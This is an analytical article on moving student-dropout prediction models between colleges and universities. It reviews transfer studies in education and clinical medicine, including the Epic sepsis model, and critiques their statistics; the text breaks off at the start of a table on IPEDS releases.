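The community college's simplest option is to run the university's model as it is. Staff enter each student's facts into the formula and get a probability of leaving. This doesn't require past outcomes, so even a college that opened last year can do it. But staff need the same facts the model uses, in the same form, so a college that doesn't collect high school grades cannot run a model that uses them.

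### Direct, voting and stacked transfer

Gardner and colleagues compared three ways of using models from other institutions. In the formulas below, f_S(x) is the probability of leaving that a model trained at institution S gives to a student with record x. A local model at the target institution T predicts

p(x) = f_T(x).

Direct transfer replaces it with the model of a single source institution:

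p(x) = f_S(x).

A college that can get models from m institutions may not know which of them to trust. Voting transfer averages their probabilities:

p(x) = [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_m(x)] / m.

In voting transfer, if three models give a student 0.30, 0.50 and 0.40, the result is 0.40. This method needs no outcomes from the college either, but the college has to reach an agreement with each source and convert its records for each model.

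Averaging the models' predictions with equal weights does not give the models equal influence. A model from a place where few students leave spreads its probabilities over a narrow range, so the average mostly follows the other models. Suppose one source loses 2% of its students and another loses 43%. The first source's model might give two students probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01, while the second's gives them 0.50 and 0.55. The averages are 0.27 and 0.28, so the second student ranks higher, even though the first model rated the first student's risk four times as high. Gardner and colleagues note that an institution could choose better weights by testing them on its own outcomes, but it would need outcome data to do so.

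Stacked transfer does require the target's own past records with known outcomes. The college runs all the models on its past students, adds the predictions to each student's record as extra columns,

x̃ = [x₁, …, x_d, f₁(x), …, f_m(x)],

and trains a new model g on the longer records, so that p(x) = g(x̃). The borrowed models stay as they were, and g works out how much to rely on each. Gardner and colleagues also included the target's local model among the columns. Any college that can do this could simply train a local model, so stacking is worth the trouble only if it does better than that.

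### The test at four universities

Researchers often simulate transfer between institutions by splitting one dataset into pieces. Gardner and colleagues studied transfer across real institutional barriers, between four American public universities. After a year of work on a common schema, each university processed its own records, and the universities exchanged model weights once. The models used data on first-year students in four-year bachelor's programmes, including first-term grades, units taken and failed, admission test scores, age, sex, ethnicity and field of study.

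The researchers trained models on students who entered before autumn 2019. They used half of the autumn 2019 intake to choose among the models and the other half for testing. A college would also apply a borrowed model to students who arrive after the training data ends. The researchers tried penalised logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees (a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) and neural networks. Logistic regression did best, and the other two gave a similar overall pattern.

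The table shows the change in AUC when each university replaced its local logistic regression with a borrowed model or a combination. Negative numbers mean worse ranking than the local model, and an asterisk marks a difference statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Target | Training students | Retention | Direct transfer, by source | Voting | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 80% | B −0.019; C −0.015; D −0.057* | −0.022 | +0.010 |
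| B | 1,000 | 57% | A −0.022; C +0.004; D −0.041 | +0.025 | +0.026 |
| C | 20,000 | 94% | A −0.094*; B −0.079*; D −0.043 | −0.050 | +0.006 |
| D | 30,000 | 98% | A −0.039; B +0.019; C +0.013 | +0.003 | 0.000 |

Nine of the twelve direct transfers lowered the AUC, but only three of the losses were significant. The average loss across all twelve was 0.031. The paper's text lists university D both among the sites where direct transfer matched local models and among those with mixed results. The second mention should be C, since all the significant losses in the table are at A and C.

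Transfer between two universities worked better in one direction than the other. A's model lost 0.094 at C, while C's model lost only 0.015 at A. B's model ranked D's students about as well as D's own model did, although B's was trained on about 1,000 students and D's on 30,000. This is probably because the two models learned from similar numbers of leavers, about 430 at B (43% of its students) and about 600 at D (2%).

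Voting transfer did better than the average direct transfer at all four universities. At A, C and D, the best single source did slightly better than voting, but a college without outcome data cannot know which source that is. Voting protects it from a poor choice, such as using A's model at C.

Gardner and colleagues found no significant difference between voting and local models at any institution, and concluded that the two perform similarly. Stacking brought no detectable improvement over either. They tried four rules for choosing which models to stack, including one that used all eleven candidates from each institution.

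### What the test could have detected

A test can fail to find a difference because there is none or because it has too little data. How precisely a test measures an AUC, written A here, depends on the number of leavers n₁ and the number of stayers n₀. Gardner and colleagues used the standard formula:

SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (n₁n₀) }.

When leavers are rare, the standard error of the AUC depends mostly on how many there are. The training data seem to cover six intakes, from 2013 to 2018. If D's intakes were similar in size, each had about 5,000 students, and half an intake contained about 50 leavers. With an AUC of 0.75, the formula gives a standard error of 0.04, so the true AUC could easily be 0.08 higher or lower. By the same reasoning, B had about 36 leavers to test on.

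The reported standard errors for the difference in AUC between voting and local models are 0.016 at A, 0.030 at C, 0.062 at B and 0.066 at D. At B and D, AUC would have had to fall by more than 0.12 for the loss to be significant. The significant losses from direct transfer appeared at A and C, where the test was precise enough to detect them, so direct transfer may have worked no better at B and D.

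To show that voting is as good as a local model, a college would decide how large a loss it could accept and check that the data rule out a larger one. The next table gives the largest plausible loss for each university, using a one-sided 95% limit.

| Target | Change in AUC under voting | Largest plausible loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.022 | 0.048 |
| B | +0.025 | 0.077 |
| C | −0.050 | 0.099 |
| D | +0.003 | 0.106 |

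If the college could accept a loss of 0.05, voting would pass only at A. At C the p-value was 0.096, although the paper's text reports all the p-values as above 0.1. The four changes, weighted by precision, average a loss of about 0.024, with a standard error of 0.013. Voting probably reduces accuracy slightly, though the data are also consistent with no loss.

The standard errors may also be too large. Both models scored the same students, but the formula appears to treat them as if they had scored separate groups. A paired comparison would probably have been more precise, and might have shown the losses at A and C more clearly.

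A small loss in AUC may not matter much to a college without a local model. If a local model would have had an AUC of 0.78, a borrowed one at 0.74 is still far better than guessing. It is less clear whether the four universities represent other colleges. All four were public four-year institutions with the staff to spend a year on data preparation, and only B, with 57% retention, lost as large a share of its students as a typical two-year college. Yao and colleagues later tested many more pairs among 27 institutions.

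The study also measured only how well the models ranked students by risk, not whether the predicted probabilities were accurate. The three models that voted at B came from universities where 20%, 6% and 2% of students left, an average of about 9%, while 43% of B's own students left. Because B's students were weaker, the models would predict somewhat higher probabilities of leaving there, but B would probably still have to recalibrate them.

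### Differences between groups of students

Borrowing did not clearly make models less fair. The table gives the AUC gap across Gardner and colleagues' four groups of students.

| Target | Local | Direct transfer (range) | Voting | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.140 | 0.109–0.143 | 0.122 | 0.157 |
| B | 0.311 | 0.241–0.356 | 0.255 | 0.308 |
| C | 0.121 | 0.093–0.187 | 0.083 | 0.121 |
| D | 0.321 | 0.328–0.492 | 0.364 | 0.327 |

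Voting narrowed the gap at three universities and widened it at D, but the standard errors, from about 0.03 at A to more than 0.1 at D, are too large for these changes to mean much. The gaps in the local models are the bigger problem. At B, the local model's AUC was 0.31 higher for one group than for another, so a college that rejected borrowing for the sake of fairness would still have had an unfair model.

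Gardner and colleagues concluded that 20 of the 24 models had a gap significantly above zero. That test is too lenient because the AUC gap is the largest of the six differences between four groups, so chance alone makes it positive even for a model that performs equally well for every group. Minority students made up 14% of D's training data, so if D had 50 leavers in its test set, perhaps three were men from minority groups, too few for a reliable AUC.

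In 17 of the 24 models, women who were not from an underrepresented minority had the lowest AUC. Looking at sex and minority status separately would have hidden much of this pattern. After allowing for the institution and the type of transfer, the researchers found no sign that more accurate models had larger gaps (p = 0.73).

### Larger losses, and one large gain

Other studies have found bigger losses. Gardner and colleagues cite work on outlining brain tumours in scans, where direct transfer reduced accuracy at nine of ten institutions. They also describe a 2014 project by Jayaprakash and colleagues, who built an early-alert model for students in academic difficulty at a liberal arts college and then used it at four partner institutions. Recall, the share of struggling students that the model flagged, was 85% at the source and between 61% and 84% at the partners, averaging 75%. Gardner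 and colleagues considered this level of recall still useful in practice.

Recall alone is a poor measure of a model, though, because a model that flagged every student would have a recall of 100%. If the partners kept the source's threshold, recall could have dropped because the predicted probabilities were lower, as in the example of the university and the community college, even if the model ranked students just as well. Gardner and colleagues give no specificity or AUC for the partners, so it is unclear how much worse the ranking was, if at all.

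A borrowed model can also beat a local one by a wide margin. In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) used records of 50,106 stays at 46 American hospitals to predict deaths. They trained one logistic regression on half the data and tested it at hospitals left out of the training. They had expected it to do considerably worse at new hospitals, but on average it did only slightly worse than in cross-validation, where its AUC was 0.854.

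At the largest test hospital, the borrowed model had an AUC of 0.849. A local model started at 0.614 and reached 0.796 after 2,400 patients. The pattern was similar at two other hospitals. An institution with a thousand records might therefore do better with a model trained on records pooled from many other places than with its own. A vendor may be able to pool records this way, but a group of colleges under FERPA mostly cannot, and voting transfer is the closest alternative available to them.

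Performance at the unseen hospitals varied widely around the average. The AUC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933. The ratio of observed to expected deaths ranged from 0.56 to 1.43, so at one hospital 44% fewer patients died than the model predicted and at another 43% more did. Some of this variation is chance, since the smallest hospitals had only about 500 stays. But a hospital deciding whether to adopt the model would not know in advance where in these ranges it would fall.

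### Why accuracy falls

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, argue that hospitals should expect a model to fail at a new site. Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease in 1961, and it failed on data from elsewhere. Lasko and colleagues define a site as a place at a particular time, so a model can also fail where it was trained, a few years later. They separate causes that a model's builders can control from causes in how institutions produce their data.

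Overfitting is the most familiar cause that builders can control. An overfitted model does worse on any new students, including the source university's own, so the problem isn't specific to transfer. The university can check for it by testing the model on its next intake. If the AUC has already dropped there, the college should not attribute its own lower AUC to its students.

An information leak occurs when the training data contain something that would not be available when the model makes a prediction. A sepsis model that learns from antibiotic orders has a leak, because doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. Gardner and colleagues' common schema includes the share of first-term units from which a student withdrew. A student who has withdrawn from everything has practically left, so a model can rank that student correctly without helping an adviser. If the college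 wants predictions in October, before most withdrawals, it will get a lower AUC than the university reported.

Some models predict something other than what their users need to know. Lasko and colleagues describe a 1997 model of survival in hospital patients with pneumonia. Its builders hoped to use it to decide who could safely go home. Hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, so their survival rates were good and the model gave them a low risk. At home, without that care, their risk would have been high.

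A retention model can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the university already calls every student who fails a first-term course, and many of them stay as a result. Its model will treat a failed course as only a mild warning sign. At a college that makes no such calls, a failed course may be a much stronger sign that a student will leave, and the borrowed model would underestimate the dropout risk of the students a call could help.

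Differences in how common the outcome is are easier to deal with, at least in simple models, but Lasko and colleagues point out that the underlying variation is in its causes. Some kinds of case are also easier to predict than others. Students who leave because they are failing are probably easier to identify than students with good grades who leave to transfer or because their family circumstances change. A college with more of the second kind will see a lower AUC even if the model predicts each kind as well as it did at the university.

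The hardest causes to remove are differences in how institutions observe people. Hospitals differ in which tests they order, when they order them and what equipment they use. Even a missing test is informative, because it can mean the doctor was not worried. Gardner and colleagues filled in missing SAT scores with the median. That may work at a university where few scores are missing, but at a college that does not ask for the SAT, the model would treat almost every student as having the median score.

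Lasko and colleagues give an example from eye medicine that isolates the effect of equipment. A system for deciding which patients to refer to a specialist made errors in 5.5% of cases on the type of retinal scanner it was developed on and 46% on another. Its first stage turned the scan into a map of tissue layers, and its second stage made a recommendation from the map. When its builders retrained only the first stage on images from the new scanner, the error rate fell to 3%. The second stage, which held the medical knowledge, didn't need retraining.

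Few retention models can be split this cleanly. Lasko and colleagues doubt that a source institution could make a hospital-records model more portable by removing all the variables that depend on local practice. Nearly every variable depends on it to some extent, and removing them would take away much of the model's accuracy. They know of no experiment that has measured how much each kind of cause contributes to the usual loss when a model is transferred.

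### When the relationship itself differs

One remedy is to correct for differences in the mix of patients. Ren, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, training models at four Boston-area hospitals to predict whether a psychiatric patient would be readmitted within 30 days. Conditions for transfer were unusually good because the hospitals belonged to the same health system, were in the same area and kept their records in a shared repository. The data covered 52,237 hospital stays, and the researchers trained on equal-sized samples from each hospital so that the larger ones would have no advantage.

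They measured performance mainly by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged patients who did return) with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The average F1 was 0.661 when a model stayed at its own hospital and 0.616 when it moved to another. The researchers then reweighted the training data to resemble the target hospital's patients. They merged the two hospitals' records, estimated the probability q(x) that a patient with characteristics x came from the target, and gave each source patient the weight

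w(x) = q(x) / (1 − q(x)).

The method weights each patient by the odds that a patient of that type comes from the target, so an 80% chance gives a weight of four and a 20% chance gives a weight of a quarter. Almost none of the scores improved substantially. The method also requires both hospitals' records in one place, which institutions that exchange models are trying to avoid.

Reweighting may not have helped because the same predictors were related to readmission differently at each hospital. Ten extra days in hospital went with about 17% lower odds of readmission at Massachusetts General Hospital and about 14% higher odds at Brigham and Women's Hospital. At McLean, a specialist psychiatric hospital, length of stay made no difference in the logistic regression. An anxiety diagnosis went with 37% lower odds at Massachusetts General and 10% higher odds at McLean. Reweighting changes how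 much each patient counts, but no choice of weights for one hospital's patients is likely to reproduce an opposite relationship at another hospital.

Ren and colleagues suggest that patients with milder symptoms at Massachusetts General may have gone home quickly and relapsed, which would make the true relationship there U-shaped. A single curve shared by all the hospitals is an unlikely explanation, because median stays were similar at Massachusetts General (six days) and Brigham and Women's (five days).

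The study has weaknesses as evidence about transfer. Its local models were poor, with an AUC above 0.6 only at Massachusetts General, so they had little accuracy to lose. The two smaller hospitals had fewer than 1,500 stays each, so the estimates for them are uncertain. A random forest from McLean also transferred well, ranking Massachusetts General's patients almost as accurately as the hospital's own model. Both models relied mainly on length of stay. Still, the opposite effects of length of stay are statistically significant, and they occurred between hospitals that are far more alike than a university and a community college.

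### The Epic sepsis model

The largest test of direct transfer took place in routine hospital care. Epic Systems, whose software had 42% of the American acute-care market in 2024, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, a penalised logistic regression with fixed weights.

In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic's own figures were 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. AUCs elsewhere ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction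 Model of Sepsis*.

Several of the causes that Lasko and colleagues describe contributed. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Patient mix mattered too. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

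Changing the outcome definition alone can change a model's AUC substantially. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 patient encounters. The AUC for the same patients was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three accepted definitions was used. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUC was only 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. Most of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and healthy people are easy to rank below very sick ones. A vendor's AUC and a hospital's can therefore differ by 0.1 or more because of differences in outcome definition and patient mix alone.

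The second version, released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained the model locally. The second version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, while the first version, running in the background at the same sites, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84.

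That is a large improvement, but it is unclear how much of it came from local training, because Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed earlier problems with its method. The study did not test the new version without local training. Even with local training, the sites needed very different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its threshold at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site.

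Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined 22 studies of Epic's models. As reported in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the average AUC was 0.65 for sepsis, 0.70 for unplanned readmission and 0.79 for deterioration on the ward, all lower than Epic's own figures. Epic replied that most of the studies covered its first-generation models and that hospitals can now adapt the sepsis model locally. According to Wong and colleagues, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version of the sepsis model in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

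Dutta and colleagues ran the model silently before they considered using it in care. It scored every patient every 15 minutes for more than five months, and no clinician saw the results. The college can test the university's model the same way, but it would take a year. It would score its new students in the autumn, leave the scores unused, and compare them with who returned twelve months later. With 1,000 students and 400 leavers, the formula above gives a standard error of about 0.016 for an AUC of 0.75, as precise as the test at university A. The college would also see whether the predicted probabilities add up to roughly 400.

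## Choosing a source model from public statistics about institutions

A college with no past outcomes cannot test the available models. Voting transfer avoids having to choose one, but the college then has to deal with every source institution. It could instead use the model from the institution that most resembles it on public statistics such as size, student mix and completion rates. The comparison requires no student records, so the college can make it before contacting any other institution.

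Gardner and colleagues compared only four universities and cautioned that their results might not extend to institutions that differ more in their students or in why students leave. Yao and colleagues studied a more varied set of institutions, with community colleges as the targets.

### 27 institutions and 64 public facts

The records came from four public research universities in three states and 23 community colleges in one southeastern state. They covered more than 800,000 first-time students who entered between autumn 2013 and autumn 2019. Yao and colleagues converted the records to a common schema and predicted whether each student would return to the same institution the following autumn. They trained on the 2013 to 2018 intakes and tested on the 2019 intake.

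The researchers left out later intakes because of the pandemic. But the test outcomes still fell within it, because students who entered in autumn 2019 had to decide whether to return in autumn 2020. This affected both local and borrowed models, and may have narrowed the difference between them if patterns that a local model had learned from earlier years stopped holding.

The universities served only as sources. Each of the 23 colleges could borrow from 26 other institutions, which makes 598 pairs of source and target: 506 between two colleges and 92 from a university to a college. For each pair, the researchers applied the source's model unchanged and subtracted its AUC from the AUC of the college's own model. The result is the AUC loss, which is positive when borrowing is worse. (The paper's prose reverses the sign of its own formula here, but its results make sense only if a positive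 number is a loss.)

The losses may differ elsewhere for two reasons. First, all the models were neural networks, because the researchers also wanted to try continued training and adaptation, whereas logistic regression did best in Gardner and colleagues' study. Second, the average institution contributed about 30,000 students over the seven intakes. A college with a few hundred records would have a much weaker model of its own, so it would lose less by borrowing one.

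The public statistics came from the Integrated Postsecondary Education Data System (IPEDS), which the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) runs for the US Department of Education. Institutions that take part in federal student aid must report to it every year. They report totals, with no student-level information (NCES, *IPEDS Survey Components*). In 2022–23 there were 5,983 such institutions, of which 1,569 were two-year colleges (NCES, *ACTS Supporting Statement B Revision 3*, 2025). Yao and colleagues took 64 variables in six categories: school characteristics, academic composition, demographic composition, completion rates, cost, and financial aid.

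### How the similarity score works

The researchers measured how alike two institutions are within each category by Gower's distance, a 1971 method that can combine numbers with yes-or-no facts and other labels. For a number, the difference between institutions x and y on fact k is

d_k = |x_k − y_k| / (largest value − smallest value),

where the largest and smallest values come from the whole list of institutions. For a label, d_k is 0 if the two institutions share it and 1 if they do not. The distance is the average of the differences, and the similarity is 1 minus the distance.

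This example uses invented figures for the university and the community college from the running example. The university has 24,000 students and the college has 4,000. Enrollment on the list ranges from 2,000 to 42,000, so the difference is 20,000 / 40,000 = 0.5. The share of part-time students is 15% at the university and 63% at the college, and it ranges from 5% to 85% on the list, so the difference is 48 / 80 = 0.6. The university awards doctorates and the college awards associate degrees, so the difference is 1. The distance is the average of the three differences, (0.5 + 0.6 + 1) / 3 = 0.7, and the similarity is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

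The score depends on which other institutions are on the list. If a university with 82,000 students were added, the range for size would double, the first difference would fall to 0.25, and the similarity would rise to 0.38, even though neither institution had changed. A score of 0.5 among these 27 institutions is therefore not comparable to a 0.5 on another list. Every fact within a category also counts equally, so a category with several measures of enrolment would mostly measure size.

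Yao and colleagues rescaled the similarities to run from 0 to 1 and then used a regression to find out which categories mattered. It fits the equation

AUC loss = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + β₆X₆ + error

to the pairs, where each X is the similarity in one category. A negative β means that more similar institutions lose less. From these coefficients the researchers built one overall score. The raw weight of category i is

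W_i = |β_i| / (1 + p_i),

where p_i is the p-value, the probability of seeing a coefficient at least that far from zero if the category had no effect. They divided the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and took the weighted average of the similarities.

The next table shows the calculation for two possible sources, the university and a neighbouring community college, using invented coefficients and similarities. It omits cost because the researchers left it out of the score.

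| Category | β | p-value | Final weight | Similarity of university | Similarity of neighbouring college |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School characteristics | −0.06 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Academic composition | −0.04 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Demographic composition | −0.02 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Completion rates | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Financial aid | −0.01 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
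| Overall score | | | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.79 |

The college would borrow from its neighbour. Yao and colleagues call the source with the highest score the "Most Similar Training Institution".

The p-values contribute very little to this. A p-value cannot exceed 1, so dividing by 1 + p can at most halve a weight, even for a category whose apparent effect is pure noise. Without the p-values, the two scores in the table would be 0.25 and 0.78.

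### What similarity predicted

The AUC of a borrowed model varied substantially with its source. AUC losses were smaller when the two institutions were more alike in school characteristics, academic composition, demographic composition and completion rates. Together, the six categories accounted for 60% of the variance in AUC loss (R² = 0.600).

The researchers dropped similarity in cost because it was associated with larger losses. There is no obvious reason a model should transfer worse between colleges that charge similar fees. A likelier explanation is that the six similarities are correlated, since a research university differs from a community college on nearly all of them. A regression then has trouble separating their effects and can give a category a misleading sign. For the same reason, the other weights are an unreliable guide to which facts matter most.

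Borrowed models did worse when the overall score was below 0.5. The scores fell into two clusters, from 0.15 to 0.45 and from 0.65 to 0.95, with fairly little variation inside each.

Yao and colleagues then tested always choosing the most similar source. At 21 of the 23 colleges, the chosen model had a higher AUC than the expected AUC of a random choice. The paper shows the sizes of these gains only in a chart.

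Overall, the chosen models did notably better than random ones but notably worse than local ones, so a college with enough records should still train its own model. The researchers compared sets of AUCs by Wasserstein distance, which for sets of equal size is the average gap between values at the same rank. They counted a difference as notable if the distance was more than 5% of the range of the data. If AUCs ran from 0.60 to 0.80, a distance above 0.01 would count. This rule is the researchers' own and does not account for sampling error.

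Similarity between institutions helped very little with fairness, as the same six categories explained only 5.6% of the variance in the AUC gap. Similarity in school characteristics, academic composition and cost was associated with slightly smaller gaps, while similarity in completion rates was associated with larger ones. Choosing the most similar source did not significantly reduce the gap.

Some of that may be measurement error, because estimates of the gap are unreliable when groups are small. If half the variance in the measured gaps were noise, no set of facts could explain more than the other half. The gap may also depend more on the target than on the source. The gap at each of the four universities in Gardner and colleagues' study stayed in roughly the same range whichever source the model came from. If that holds for community colleges, looking for a fairer source will achieve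 little.

### Problems with the test

Yao and colleagues do not discuss the problems in this part, which follow from their description of the method. An outsider can use their published code to recompute the similarity scores but not the AUC losses, because the student records came through research partnerships.

The researchers tested the score on the same pairs they had used to derive its weights. Every coefficient in the table above is negative, so ranking sources by the overall score is nearly the same as ranking them by the loss that the regression predicts. That regression was fitted to the actual losses of all these pairs, including those of the college that is supposedly choosing a source. A college outside the study would have to rely on weights fitted without its own losses.

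With six coefficients and 598 pairs, the advantage would normally be slight. But the pairs share institutions, so they carry much less information than 598 independent observations. If one college's local AUC were 0.03 too high on the test intake by chance, all 26 losses at that college would be 0.03 too large. Similarly, a badly trained source model distorts the loss in every pair that uses it. The paper's regression has no term for this dependence, so its p-values are probably too small and its confidence intervals too narrow.

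A fairer test would leave out one college at a time. The researchers would remove the 48 pairs that involve it, fit the weights to the other 550, use those weights to choose a source for the college, and only then look at the AUC. To check the 60%, they could shuffle the public facts among the 27 institutions, giving each one another's size and student mix, and repeat the regression thousands of times. If the shuffled facts rarely explained as much, the finding would be sound.

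The two clusters are a more serious problem, because they may only separate community colleges from research universities. The paper doesn't identify the pairs in each cluster, but one would expect a gap between 0.45 and 0.65 if the low scores came from the 92 university-to-college pairs and the high ones from the 506 pairs of colleges. If so, one fact, the type of institution, could provide most of the predictive value of the 64.

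A rough calculation shows how easily this could happen. Suppose university models lost 0.09 of AUC on average and college models lost 0.02, and that the losses within each type varied at random, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between the types would contribute a variance of

(92/598) × (506/598) × 0.07² ≈ 0.00064,

and the variation within types would contribute 0.02² = 0.0004. The type of source alone would then account for about 61% of the variance, even though similarity would be useless for choosing one college over another.

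The 23 colleges are also in one state, while at least two of the universities are elsewhere. The colleges probably have similar transfer rules, funding and record-keeping. Models may therefore transfer well between them as much because of the shared state system as because of anything in IPEDS, and a college in another state would not benefit from that system. Yao and colleagues could separate these explanations only partly. Running the regression on the 506 pairs of colleges would show whether the public facts help within one type and one state.

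An R² over all pairs also combines two uses of the predictions: deciding whether to borrow a model and choosing which one to borrow. Some colleges may do badly with every borrowed model, perhaps because their students are unusual. Predicting that helps a college decide whether to borrow at all, but it doesn't help the college pick a source. The paper does not report how well similarity ranks the 26 sources for a given college, which is the relevant measure for that choice.

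### What a random choice is worth

Random choice is a weak baseline because it includes the universities. Under the invented losses above, models from the 4 universities among each college's 26 possible sources would lose an extra 0.07 in AUC, which lowers the average AUC of a random choice by about 0.011. A model picked at random from only the community colleges would beat that average about 70% of the time, or at 16 of the 23 colleges.

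The rule did better than that, at 21 of the 23 colleges. If the results were independent, choosing a college model at random would do as well less than 2% of the time, so similarity may be useful beyond identifying the type of source. But the results are not independent, the 0.011 depends on invented losses, and the weights were set using the same outcomes they were tested on. The evidence supports choosing another community college over a research university fairly well, but it gives little support for using public statistics to choose among community colleges.

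Yao and colleagues did not try voting transfer, which beat the average single source in Gardner and colleagues' study and would have been a more demanding comparison. They could also have compared the chosen source with the best of the 26, to see how much of the possible gain the rule captures, or with the source that had the most training records.

A college that has to decide now could combine the two methods by ruling out research universities, preferring colleges in its own state, and averaging the predictions of models from three or four that resemble it. Nobody has tested this combination on these data, but it avoids relying on small differences between scores. It also differs from what both research teams hoped for, which was that well-resourced universities would help colleges that lack staff. A university could still help by building the common schema and writing the training code,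 and leave the training to a college with plenty of records.

### Differences between courses

Many prediction models in education are meant to find students who are about to fail a particular course, and institution-wide averages conceal differences between courses. In *Contexts Matter but How?*, Xu, Olson and colleagues (2024) looked for course features associated with changes in accuracy and fairness when a model moves from one course to another. According to Yao and colleagues, the study proposed a procedure for analysing how differences in context affect whether such models are portable. Renzhe Yu worked on both studies, and the later one, by Yao and colleagues, applies a similar idea to whole institutions.

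Context can also be included in the model. Muñoz-Merino and Delgado Kloos set out to analyse how "global" models, trained on data from many courses, could work better in new courses, and whether adding variables that describe the course would help. A retention model could likewise include the institution's size and completion rate. But the model can learn how those variables relate to retention only from students at many institutions, which again requires pooling records or training across sites.

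*Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (2026) tested models that use students' activity in online course systems. Accuracy fell when a model was moved between settings with different course pacing, participation incentives or outcome rates. IPEDS has no data on pacing or incentives, so a week without logging in could mean different things at two colleges that match on all 64 public facts.

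The type of model mattered too. Elastic net, a form of penalised regression, stayed above chance in the early weeks of term when transferred within one institution, while random forests and gradient-boosted trees often lost more performance. Yao and colleagues measured losses only for neural networks, which are also flexible models, so a college that borrows a logistic regression may lose less than their results suggest.

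### Differences in how features relate to the outcome

A related study, *When the Past Misleads* (Yao, Tang and colleagues, 2025), suggests why public statistics can only partly predict how well a model will transfer. It used 12 years of records from 23 community colleges, probably the same ones, to test whether adding older intakes to the training data improves a retention model. It separated changes in the mix of students from changes in how features relate to the outcome.

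To estimate the second kind of change, they found each student's nearest neighbours, the past students with the most similar records, and used the share who had the outcome as that student's probability of it. They did this in both the training and test data and measured the difference between the two sets of probabilities. Part of that difference could come from a change in the mix of students, which also changes who a student's neighbours are. They predicted that part from the measured change in mix and subtracted it.

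Changes in how features relate to retention were a key reason older data made the models worse. In simulations, a change in the mix of students alone had no significant effect on accuracy. These shifts were between years, not colleges, but the same distinction applies when one college borrows another's model. IPEDS describes the mix of students and how often they complete, but the more damaging difference is in what, for example, a low first-term grade implies. Measuring that difference requires student records with outcomes from both colleges. Colleges with similar public statistics may also have similar relationships between features and retention, which would explain why the statistics have any predictive value, but the statistics don't measure those relationships.

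The study also implies that, if old relationships mislead, a model that a very similar college trained on its 2012 to 2016 intakes may do worse than a recent model from a less similar college. A college choosing a source model should therefore check when the training data end as well as where they come from. Yao and colleagues' similarity score does not account for the age of the data, because all 27 institutions trained their models on the same years.

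*When the Past Misleads* gave each college its own baseline in its regressions, unlike the earlier study. It cites the earlier study's finding that models tend to transfer better between more similar institutions, but does not test it again.

### Using public statistics to adjust the source

A university could use the college's published statistics to adjust how it trains its model, as well as to decide whether the college is a good match. In *Evaluation of the Instance Weighting Strategy for Transfer Learning*, Luzan and Brooks (2024) reweighted the source institution's students, much as Ren and colleagues did with psychiatric patients. The model fitted better overall and for every demographic group they considered but, as Yao and colleagues point out, the method again required data from both institutions.

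A cruder version would need only IPEDS data. Suppose 10% of the university's students are part-time, and the college's published figure is 60%. The university could give each part-time student in its records a weight of 60 / 10 = 6 and each full-time student a weight of 40 / 90 = 0.44, retrain the model, and send it to the college. The college would disclose only what was already public.

Weighting would correct only for the characteristics that the university used. Public tables usually give shares for one or two characteristics at a time, so they may not include the number of part-time students over 25 who also receive a federal grant. Weighting some students more heavily would also make the model depend on relatively few students. It could not correct for a relationship that differs between the two places. For example, part-time study may be a sign of trouble at the university, while at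 the college it is the normal way to combine a course with a job.

### Is IPEDS still complete and current?

The method depends on a dataset from NCES, a government agency that lost most of its capacity in 2025 through deep cuts to its staff and contracts. According to Pell Institute's *NCES One Year Later*, the agency immediately suspended most of its activities except IPEDS and the national school assessment. It has since hired back about a dozen people and issued a new contract for IPEDS. Most of its sample surveys have not returned. College Navigator, the website where the public could look up individual colleges, has not returned either, so a college that wants to compare sources now has to work with the data files.

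The IPEDS releases have continued on much the same schedule:

| Release | Contents | Date |
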